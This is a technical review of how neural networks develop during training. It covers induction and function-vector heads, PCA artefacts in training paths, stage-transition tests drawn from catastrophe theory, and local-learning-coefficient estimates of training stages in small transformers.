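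$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3N}.$$

Here $N$ is the length of the sequence, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F$ are constants that depend on the chains. Attention depends exponentially on $\beta$ and $\delta$, so once they are large enough, a little more growth makes the loss drop so sharply that it appears to jump, even though the parameters change gradually.

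The time to reach the cliff is proportional to $N/H_N$, or roughly $N/\ln N$. Lengthening the sequence from 512 to 1,024 symbols should therefore increase this time by a factor of 1.8, compared with 4 under Muşat and colleagues' law. Each law matched simulations of its own task, so the formation time of an induction head must depend heavily on the task and the training method. Gibson and colleagues also confirmed their law in a less simplified transformer, but they note that it does not account for more sophisticated optimisers or position encodings.

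Gibson and colleagues also tested the explanation for the plateau. The push on $\delta$ comes mainly from a slight tendency of the chains to return to the symbol from two steps earlier. They removed this tendency by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence. The theory predicts that $\delta$ then grows in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$, while $\beta$ still grows in proportion to $t$. Both predictions were correct. This is much stronger evidence than a matching jump, because the theory predicted which curve would change shape and how.

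When the training data come from few chains, the transformer can memorise them instead of forming an induction head. At 94 chains, near the boundary between these outcomes, some of the 64 runs with different seeds formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 iterations. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of previous-symbol attention without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced its input, raised that number tenfold. Whether the head forms therefore depends partly on which solution the network learns faster.

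### Several circuits in succession

Copying solves the tasks above, but a model often has to infer a rule from examples. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *Beyond Induction Heads*. Three different rules assign labels to the same 64 classes of item. The model sees four examples labelled by one of the rules and then has to label a new item. It generally can't copy the new item's label from the examples.

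A transformer with one head in each of its two layers learned this in three abrupt steps:

1. It used only the new item and ignored the examples, with an accuracy of 30–40%.
2. It also used the labels in the examples, but not which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
3. It combined each item with its label, used the pairs to infer the rule, and reached 100%.

Measures of attention changed at the same points as accuracy. To go beyond co-occurrence, Minegishi and colleagues isolated the circuit from the middle stage. They trained models on a simpler version with two rules, and masked the attention so that only this circuit could operate. The new item then has two possible labels, one under each rule. If one of these already belongs to another item in the examples, it can't be the answer. With $K$ classes, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess,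 so the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

The formula gives 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, and the trained models matched it closely, so the circuit is enough to explain the height of that plateau.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose much more smoothly. The attention measures still showed the middle circuit around step 30,000. One head ended up ignoring the examples, and the other ended up using them fully. A network can therefore reorganise internally while its accuracy rises smoothly.

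When the items were noisier or some classes were much more common than others, the early plateaus disappeared. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the early circuits did not form, but a missing plateau is weak evidence for this. In the two-rule version with 256 classes, for example, the middle circuit would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it could form without producing a visible step.

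### Function-vector heads

Large language models also infer rules from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", the answer is "dry", which an induction head cannot copy because the word does not appear in the text. Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, produce an output that represents the task, which here is to give the opposite of a word.

Yin and Steinhardt identified such heads by recording each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then inserted this average into prompts in which the example answers were shuffled. The head's function-vector score is

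$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{average inserted}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled prompt alone}).$$

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% of induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But heads in one group usually scored higher on the other measure than about 90% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, they removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and did the reverse in another test.

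In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The difference grew with model size. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Large models can therefore do these tasks without most of their pure induction heads. Copying may still matter, because heads that do both jobs were deliberately left in place.

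The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which is based on token losses. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two measures therefore largely reflect different abilities. Text often repeats names and phrases, so copying can improve predictions late in a passage without helping a model infer a new task.

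The two kinds of head may still be connected during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which later declined, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, but the order alone can't establish this. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose, so function-vector heads do not easily explain the first gains in accuracy.

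### Training with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the stepping-stone idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights but left out the loss on any token that completed a repeated pair, such as "Potter" after a second "Harry". The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, but predicting them correctly did not lower its loss.

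At step 5,000, this model copied random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the low accuracy was not due to the smaller amount of training signal. Only one head ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and induction heads no longer formed abruptly.

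Few-shot learning still developed in the modified model. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, it reached an average accuracy of 22.1% when the examples did not contain the correct answer, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. When the examples could contain the correct answer, the modified model scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In the tests without the correct answer, both models began to improve at about the same time. This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not require the sudden formation of many induction heads. Weaker copying might still help, because at the end of training the modified model still copied about a third as accurately as the ordinary one. The main comparison used a single seed, although two further runs showed similar trends.

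In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, adding repeated random sequences to the training data. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Among models with a billion weights, the one trained only on natural text did best on tasks that require applying a simple function. Removing the top induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. Some of those induction heads may also have been function-vector heads, which would reconcile this result with Yin and Steinhardt's.

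It is therefore doubtful that induction heads produce most in-context learning on few-shot tasks in larger models, but the later evidence strengthens the claim for in-context learning measured by token loss. The sudden gain in in-context learning disappeared when Şahin and colleagues removed much of the incentive to copy. Even in the ordinary model, it was absent at tokens that copying could not predict. These results provide some of the causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues lacked for models too large for their ablations.

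The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning and carry out tasks such as translating words. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. Counting concept-level heads would make the original claim more plausible, but the usual test on random tokens may miss them because random sequences contain few meaningful words to copy.

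## Turning points that come from the plot and not the network

When induction heads formed, Olsson and colleagues also saw a sharp turn in a plot of each model's path through training. Such a plot reduces thousands or millions of numbers to two, which can create a turn even if nothing unusual happened in the network. Smoothing, a logarithmic axis and the choice of checkpoints can also create or move a turn.

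### How principal component analysis draws a path

Suppose a researcher records $d$ numbers at every checkpoint, such as all the weights or the losses on 10,000 tokens. Each checkpoint $t$ is then a point $x_t$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $v_1$ along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction $v_2$, perpendicular to $v_1$, that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The position of a checkpoint on component $k$ is

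$$c_k(t) = (x_t - \bar x)\cdot v_k,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all the checkpoints. Plotting $c_1$ against $c_2$ and joining the points in order gives a path. The axes depend on which checkpoints the researcher included, so adding or removing some can change the shape of the whole path.

### A random walk that turns at half-time

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot looks like for a process in which nothing special ever happens. Their null model is a random walk, in which every step adds a random vector that has an average of zero and does not depend on earlier steps. They proved that, for a long walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more than $n$ dimensions,

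$$c_k(t) = A_k\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad A_k \propto \frac1k.$$

If the scale is set so that $A_1 = 1$, then $A_2 = \tfrac12$. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$,

$$c_2 = \tfrac12\left(2c_1^2 - 1\right) = c_1^2 - \tfrac12.$$

The path is therefore a parabola with its lowest point at $c_1 = 0$, which is at $t = n/2$, halfway through the walk. The path changes direction by 127 degrees in total, and half of this change falls within the middle fifth of the walk, so a reader could easily mistake the bend for an event.

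The random walk is equally crooked everywhere. In a space with so many dimensions, its steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so any three checkpoints form a triangle with a nearly right angle at the middle one. The bend halfway through appears only because PCA flattens the walk into two dimensions.

Component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Together, these two components capture about three quarters of the variance of a walk that has no preferred direction. A high share in the first two components is therefore not evidence that training follows a simple two-dimensional path.

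Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the random walk with the training of two image classifiers, a linear model and ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. They saved the weights at every step in three stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training, and applied PCA to each stretch separately. In the middle 1,500 of ResNet-50's 150,000 steps, the path was almost identical to that of a random walk, including the parabola. The main difference was a larger share of variance on the first component, which suggests that the weights also drifted steadily in one direction. The resemblance was weaker later in training and for the linear model. ResNet-50 learned to classify images, so its training was not merely random, but the parabola appeared anyway and therefore can't be used to distinguish learning from random movement.

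### Testing whether the turn moves

The formula suggests that a researcher can test whether a turning point is an artefact by discarding the end of the run and repeating the PCA. If a random walk lasts 10,000 steps, its plot turns at step 5,000. If the researcher discards everything after step 6,000, the turn moves to step 3,000, whereas a real event at step 5,000 would stay there. If the researcher discards everything after step 4,000, the real event would no longer be in the plot, but an artefact would reappear at step 2,000.

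Changing the spacing of the checkpoints also moves an artefact. If $w(t)$ describes how densely the checkpoints lie around step $t$, the components of a long random walk satisfy

$$\lambda_k\, c_k''(t) = -w(t)\,c_k(t), \qquad c_k' = 0 \text{ at both ends},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a constant for each component. Even spacing gives the cosines above. Logarithmic spacing, which puts most checkpoints early, pulls the turn forward. Steps that shrink during training have a similar effect, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a walk with exponentially shrinking steps looked much like the whole training run of a linear model.

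| Random walk of 10,000 steps | Turn in the plot |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced checkpoints | Step 5,000 |
| The same, cut at step 6,000 | Step 3,000 |
| Logarithmically spaced checkpoints | About step 2,300 |
| Evenly spaced, steps shrinking exponentially to 1% of their initial size | About step 1,600 |

The test has limits because new checkpoints also change the PCA axes, which may make a real turn look sharper or flatter. One can avoid PCA by measuring the angle between the network's movements in successive stretches of training, using all $d$ dimensions. For a random walk this angle stays near 90 degrees throughout, so a single real change of course should stand out.

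### The pivot at the formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues applied PCA to the losses on 10,000 tokens. They combined all the small models in one analysis and all the large models in another.

The small models had evenly spaced checkpoints over 10 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues place the change between 2.5 and 5 billion. A random walk with steps of constant size would turn at 5 billion tokens, the end of that window. If the steps shrink during training, the turn comes earlier. At the rate in the table it comes at about 1.6 billion, so steps that shrank more slowly could put it inside the window. The timing alone therefore does not rule out an artefact.

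The one-layer model is a better control. It had the same training data, checkpoints and axes as the deeper small models, but its path did not pivot. If the checkpoint schedule alone produced the turn, the one-layer model's path should have turned too. The control is imperfect because the axes were fitted to all the models together, and most of them have more than one layer, so the one-layer model's path might bend in a direction that the plot leaves out. Even so, the deeper models' predictions clearly changed in a way that the one-layer model's did not.

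The evidence from the large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues place the change 1–2% of the way through training, but the number of steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next. About six doublings remain after the checkpoint at 4.3 billion tokens, so it is roughly the eighth of 14 or 15. A random walk that moved equally far between successive checkpoints would turn at the middle one, so an artefact would appear at almost the same place as the reported pivot. The large models also had no one-layer control. For these models, the pivot therefore adds little to the evidence from the in-context learning score. Repeating the PCA without the last four checkpoints would help test for an artefact, which should move about two checkpoints earlier.

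### A detour towards a general solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues discuss this risk in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained 24 small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. Each model was trained on a fixed set of $M$ rules, and only $M$ differed between models. A model can solve this task by memorising its $M$ rules, or by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules.

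Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to the predictions of all the models together. When $M$ was small, the paths led straight to the memorising solution. At intermediate values, such as 64 or 128, they headed towards ridge regression first, then turned away. The two components captured only 27.5% of the variance, but this figure is not directly comparable to the 76% for a random walk, because the analysis combined many runs.

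In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points of this kind can be artefacts. They trust theirs because the loss on new rules, which they calculate without PCA, reaches its minimum at about the same time. This is good evidence that the detour is real, because a model should do best on new rules when it is closest to a general method and get worse as it starts to specialise.

The timing also supports this. The loss on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 for $M = 16$, 9,200 for $M = 64$ and 14,700 for $M = 128$, although every run lasted 150,000 steps and used the same checkpoints. A turn that depended only on the schedule would come at the same step in every run. Carroll and colleagues also measured the distance from each model's predictions to the two ideal solutions without reducing the dimensions, so this measurement cannot contain a PCA artefact.

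Their full set of checkpoints combined logarithmic and even spacing, and they also tried each alone. Logarithmic spacing gave similar paths to the full set, but even spacing gave noticeably different ones, so the shape of the path depends partly on the spacing. The claim that models pass close to ridge regression is based mainly on the loss and the distances.

### Sudden turns in concept space

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, avoided PCA by choosing their axes in advance. They trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. A trained classifier measured how accurately the models produced the requested colour, plotted on one axis, and the requested size, plotted on the other. In some runs, the model first drew small red circles, then its path turned sharply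 towards small blue ones.

With fixed axes, the parabola of a random walk cannot arise, but a corner can still appear without an event. Suppose accuracy on size rises along a smooth S-shaped curve centred on step 1,000, and accuracy on colour along an identical curve centred on step 2,000:

$$\text{size} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-1000)/100}}, \qquad \text{colour} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-2000)/100}}.$$

The path first rises along the size axis and then runs along the colour axis. Between steps 1,413 and 1,587 it turns by 70 degrees, although each accuracy changes by only about one percentage point. The turn comes when the accuracies are changing least, and it shows only that the model learned size before colour.

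Park and colleagues reproduced the turns with a simple set of equations in which the learning target switches during training. Since they built the switch into the equations, the match is not evidence that a real network contains such a switch.

Their interventions are much better evidence. At successive checkpoints they strengthened "blue" and weakened "large" in the model's internal representation of the request. In a separate test they asked for an exaggerated blue. In all five runs, both methods began to produce small blue circles at around step 6,000, when the path also turned. With ordinary requests, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others failed. Park and colleagues conclude that the models could already combine colour and size at the turn but did not yet do so in response to ordinary requests.

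The interventions do not depend on the plot, so they support the claim that something important changed near step 6,000. Park and colleagues tried several strengths of each intervention and reported the best result for the exaggerated requests. Reporting the best result could make the ability seem to emerge somewhat earlier, but it does not explain why both interventions started to work at about the same time in every run.

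In an experiment with photographs of faces, the researchers asked for women with hats, a combination absent from the training data. The plotted path ended near women without hats, but interventions began to produce hats at around step 500,000. An intervention can therefore reveal a change even when the plotted path doesn't complete its turn.

### Corners from a logarithmic axis or smoothing

A single curve can mislead in similar ways. Suppose that accuracy follows $1 - e^{-t/1000}$, where $t$ is the training step. On an ordinary axis, it rises fastest at the start and then levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the same values look like a sudden gain:

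| Step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

On a logarithmic step axis, the curve stays almost flat for the first two factors of ten and is steepest at step 1,000. If the onset is defined as the point where the slope increases most, it falls at step 382. On a linear axis the slope never increases, so the same rule gives no onset. Both axes are valid, but a corner that appears on only one of them is not evidence of an event during training.

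Smoothing can change where a real jump appears on a plot. Suppose researchers save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a probe jumps from 0 to 1 between steps 900 and 1,000. If they replace each value with the average of the five checkpoints centred on it, the curve starts to rise after step 700 and crosses 0.5 at step 950. If they instead average each value with the four before it, the curve starts to rise after step 900, crosses 0.5 at step 1,150 and reaches 1 at step 1,400. If two probes jumped together but were smoothed in these two different ways, their curves would cross 0.5 200 steps apart.

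Smoothing can also create corners. If one faulty measurement gives a probe value of 1 at step 1,000 and every other value is 0, the centred average is a plateau of 0.2 from step 800 to step 1,200, with a corner at each end.

Smoothing has an uneven effect when checkpoints are logarithmically spaced. If the number of steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next, a five-checkpoint window centred on step 4,000 runs from step 1,000 to step 16,000. Carroll and colleagues smoothed their curves but also published the raw ones, so readers can check whether a turning point was there before smoothing.

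### What would show a transition in the stricter sense

A turn can reflect a real change in the network and still be only a period of fast, continuous learning. Physicists expect more of a phase transition. A simple equation shows some of the additional signs. Suppose that a system's state $x$ depends on a condition $b$, which an experimenter controls, and settles where

$$x^3 - 3x = b.$$

When $b$ is between −2 and 2, $x$ has two stable values with an unstable one between them. If $b$ rises slowly from −3, $x$ stays on the lower branch until $b = 2$, then jumps from −1 to 2. If $b$ then falls, $x$ stays on the upper branch until $b = -2$, then jumps from 1 to −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. For the same $b$ between −2 and 2, $x$ can therefore be in either stable state, and values between the two are rare.

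Fluctuations also grow before a jump, because the force that returns the system to its stable state weakens. Here that force is proportional to $3x^2 - 3$, which falls from 3.75 at $x = -1.5$ to 0.63 at $x = -1.1$, so the variance of small random fluctuations grows about sixfold.

Finally, the change should become sharper as the system gets larger. In a simple system of $N$ parts that always has time to settle, the probability of the upper state near the transition might be $1/(1+e^{-Nh})$, where $h$ measures how far the condition is from the transition point. Raising this probability from 10% to 90% requires a change in $h$ of about $4.4/N$, so a system 100 times as large switches over a range one-hundredth as wide.

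The equation above is an example of the cusp model from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes with gradual causes. "Cusp" refers to the shape of a boundary in the model, not to a sharp point in a measured curve. Psychologists took up the theory because of a dispute about whether children develop in stages. According to *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004), one critic argued that nobody could test for a discontinuity because it looks the same as a continuous acceleration. Van Der Maas and Molenaar replied in *Stagewise cognitive development* with a set of tests derived from catastrophe theory, including one for two separate clusters of scores.

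### Stage tests on a network that learns about balances

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied tests of this kind to a neural network designed by James McClelland that predicts which side of a balance will go down. Young children often consider only the number of weights on each side, and later begin to take the weights' distance from the centre into account. The network had seemed to go through similar stages, but when Raijmakers and colleagues repeated the simulations, they found no evidence of stage transitions. They concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the positive results of such tests on children.

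In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), Schapiro and McClelland tested the same network with questions from a study of 314 children. The difference in distance grew and then shrank over the series of questions, so that the test could detect hysteresis. A child shows hysteresis by starting to use distance when the difference is large and continuing to use it at smaller differences on the way back. Seven children did this, and another 26 started to use distance partway through and never stopped. The network's scores formed two clusters, but it showed neither pattern in 560 tests.

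That negative result was inevitable. The network's weights were frozen during testing and its answers involved no randomness, so its answer to one question could not affect the next, as hysteresis requires. Schapiro and McClelland then added random noise and let the network's attention to weight and distance change in response to its own answers. With these changes, about 2% of the test sessions showed hysteresis, the same as among the children, and about 5% showed a lasting jump, compared with 8% among the children.

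They argue that these patterns do not prove a discontinuous change, since the extended network uses continuous processes throughout. The hysteresis came from the test session, where an adjustment reinforced the network's own answers. This kind of feedback can keep a system in one of two states, so the hysteresis is not evidence that learning itself was abrupt.

Some networks do have transitions in the stricter sense. Raijmakers and Molenaar describe a network with feedback between its neurons, in which the average activity jumps as the connections gradually strengthen. But only the activity jumps, so this example does not show that training in general has such transitions.

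To test for hysteresis in training itself, researchers would need a condition that they can raise and lower while the network learns. Training steps can't be reversed, but researchers could raise the share of repeated text in the data from 0% to 50% and then lower it again, recording the share at which induction heads form and the share at which they disappear. Hysteresis would make the heads disappear at a lower share than the one at which they formed, but slow forgetting could also do this. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with more training at each level. The gap should shrink if it is due to slow forgetting and remain if it is due to hysteresis.

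Existing experiments provide some indirect evidence. Carroll and colleagues varied the number of rules, which is a condition of this kind. Models with up to 128 rules ended close to the memorising solution, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Those with 182 and 256 rules ended between the two. Under the cusp model, intermediate states should be rare, so this result counts against a sharp transition. However, those two models were still improving slowly when training stopped, and each value of $M$ had only one run.

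## Training stages read from the shape of the loss landscape

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first divided training into stages using only how the loss varies around the current weights, then looked for matching changes in structure and behaviour. In most of the cases so far, researchers instead started with an abrupt change in what a model could do and looked inside the network for its source.

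### What the local learning coefficient counts

A loss landscape is degenerate at some point if the weights can change there without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this by how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

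$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases.

With a single weight, the volume is a length. Around a quadratic minimum, $L = w^2$, the weight can vary from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $V = 2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. Around a quartic minimum, $L = w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4.

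| Allowed excess loss, $\epsilon$ | Length, quadratic | Length, quartic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Reducing the allowed increase in loss by a factor of 100 shortens the range of allowed weight values by a factor of 10 when the loss is quadratic, but only by a factor of about 3.2 when it is quartic. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the LLC. When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, their contributions add, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$.

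The LLC does not measure steepness. The range of $w$ that keeps the loss below a given threshold is a tenth as wide for $100w^2$ as for $w^2$, but lowering the threshold shrinks both ranges by the same factor, so both minima have an LLC of 1/2.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead ran a sampling program that starts from a checkpoint $w^*$ and wanders through nearby weights. At each step, the program moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. In the ideal case, it visits weights $w$ with a probability proportional to

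$$\exp\left(-t\,L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $t$ sets how strongly it favours a low loss and $\gamma$ is the strength of the tether to the checkpoint. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = t\,\bigl(\text{average loss of the visited weights} - L(w^*)\bigr).$$

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without a tether, the average loss of the visited weights is $1/(2t)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4t)$ when it is $w^4$. Multiplying by $t$ gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

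For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They used the same random noise and batches every time, which smooths the curve without affecting its overall shape. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are therefore similar, so a smooth curve does not mean the estimates are precise.

### The stages of two small transformers

The language model has about 3 million weights in two attention layers and no MLP layers. It trained for 50,000 steps on a large collection of text. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it cannot explain any of the model's training stages.

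Hoogland and colleagues put a boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off. The idea comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks. In this theory, regions of weights compete, and after $n$ examples the winner is approximately the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n.$$

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 15. Bayesian inference favors the simpler region until about 9,100 examples, then favors the more accurate one, and the LLC jumps. If training followed the same pattern, plateaus would separate periods of change. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy.

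| Stage | Steps | Probes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the best possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model starts to use word positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
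| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The other model has about 50,000 weights and trained for 500,000 steps. Like Carroll and colleagues' models, it infers a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, the best guess without them. By step 40,000, it had learned to use them. In the next two stages, which end at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

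The LLC of this model fell throughout the third and fourth stages, while many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, shrank towards zero. If an activation is multiplied by zero, the later weights that use it no longer affect the model's output. Fifty such weights would lower the LLC by 25 if the loss had previously been quadratic in each. Hoogland and colleagues offer this explanation only as a conjecture, partly because it requires the normalisation weights to be exactly zero.

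Falls in the LLC are also a problem for the theory, because its standard examples describe rises. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to systems trained by reward, and again predicts progress from simple strategies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform better.

### How closely the changes match the boundaries

The stage boundaries and the behaviour come from different measurements, which is a strength. A mistake in the random sequences used to find induction heads, for example, cannot create a plateau in the LLC. Olsson and colleagues had already defined the main copying measures, so nobody could have designed them to fit these stages.

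The match is closest at step 900, when predictions from the current token alone are near their best and removing the position information begins to hurt the model's performance. A one-layer model showed the same changes at the same step, again at a plateau in the LLC. But this was its second plateau, because its LLC had already peaked and then fallen between steps 400 and 900, for reasons Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate.

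Elsewhere the stages match internal changes less closely. They cover the whole run, so every change falls in one of them. LM2 takes up 32% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 100, so some learning is expected during it. LM3 takes up only 4%, so a change confined to it would be a striking match. However, attention to the previous token rises through both LM3 and LM4, and in some heads it starts rising in LM2. The heads that later form the induction circuit also start to work together in LM2.

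Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. They found none in LM5, which covers two thirds of the training steps. A stronger test would fix a rule for identifying when a change begins in every probe, measure the distance from each onset to the nearest boundary, and compare these distances with those for randomly placed boundaries.

The language model went through LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds, and the regression model went through its five stages in all five seeds. In three of the language model's seeds, LM5 split into further stages. The LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so these extra boundaries may not correspond to anything in the network.

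### Choices behind a boundary

To find plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and look for places where the slope is close to zero. They acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the choice of a linear or logarithmic time axis, and how close to zero the slope must be.

The choice of time axis affects which points count as plateaus, because the slope against $\ln t$ is $t$ times the slope against $t$. If the LLC rises by 0.001 per step, its logarithmic slope is 0.5 at step 500 but 20 at step 20,000. With a tolerance of 1, the first point would count as a plateau and the second would not. A true peak or trough has zero slope on either axis. In the regression model, the boundary at step 40,000 is a peak, so it does not depend on the choice of axis. The boundary at step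 126,000 may depend on it, because the LLC falls on both sides.

These choices affect how one reads the curve. A more basic difficulty is that the LLC exists only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what the estimator gives on a plain slope with no curvature:

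$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{t^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma},$$

where $g$ is the gradient. With $t = 100$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and a gradient of length 1, the estimate is −1, though a true LLC can't be negative. The sampler has simply moved downhill and found a lower loss than at the checkpoint.

Cai then compared several versions of the estimator on five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Three versions differ only in the reference loss they subtract. Two others use the variance of the sampled losses, which needs no reference, and one of these also removes the noise caused by measuring the loss on small batches.

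| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Reference: lowest loss sampled near the checkpoint | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Reference: lowest loss sampled near the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual version, which uses the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, rises throughout training. Three others fall throughout. Only the corrected variance has a turning point, which an analyst could read as a boundary between stages. This turning point appeared in all five networks, but it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss, so the slope may have contributed to it.

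This does not refute the transformer stages. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the tether is strong enough, and earlier tests on small autoencoders also gave sensible results. But they have no theoretical explanation for why the estimator works so far from a minimum. Repeating the analysis with a second version of the estimator would be a useful check.

The tether affects the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the LLC estimate for a single trained model varies log-linearly with $\gamma$. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only between estimates made at the same settings, and even those can be distorted. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on simple networks whose true LLC is known. The standard sampler gave values that were too low at the more degenerate weights, so a real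 fall in the LLC could look larger than it is.

### A disagreement with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues also measured the curvature of the regression model's loss, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. These two measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

Their explanation is that a few very steep directions dominate both curvature measures, whereas the LLC depends on how many directions affect the loss. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction, 1 in each of 100 others, and 0 in the rest, with no higher-order terms. The trace is 1,100 and the LLC is 50.5. If 50 of the 100 directions become flat, the trace falls by less than 5%, while the LLC falls by about half. If instead the steepest curvature doubles, the trace nearly doubles and the LLC does not change. The Hessian also cannot distinguish a quartic direction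 from a completely flat one, because both have zero curvature at the minimum.

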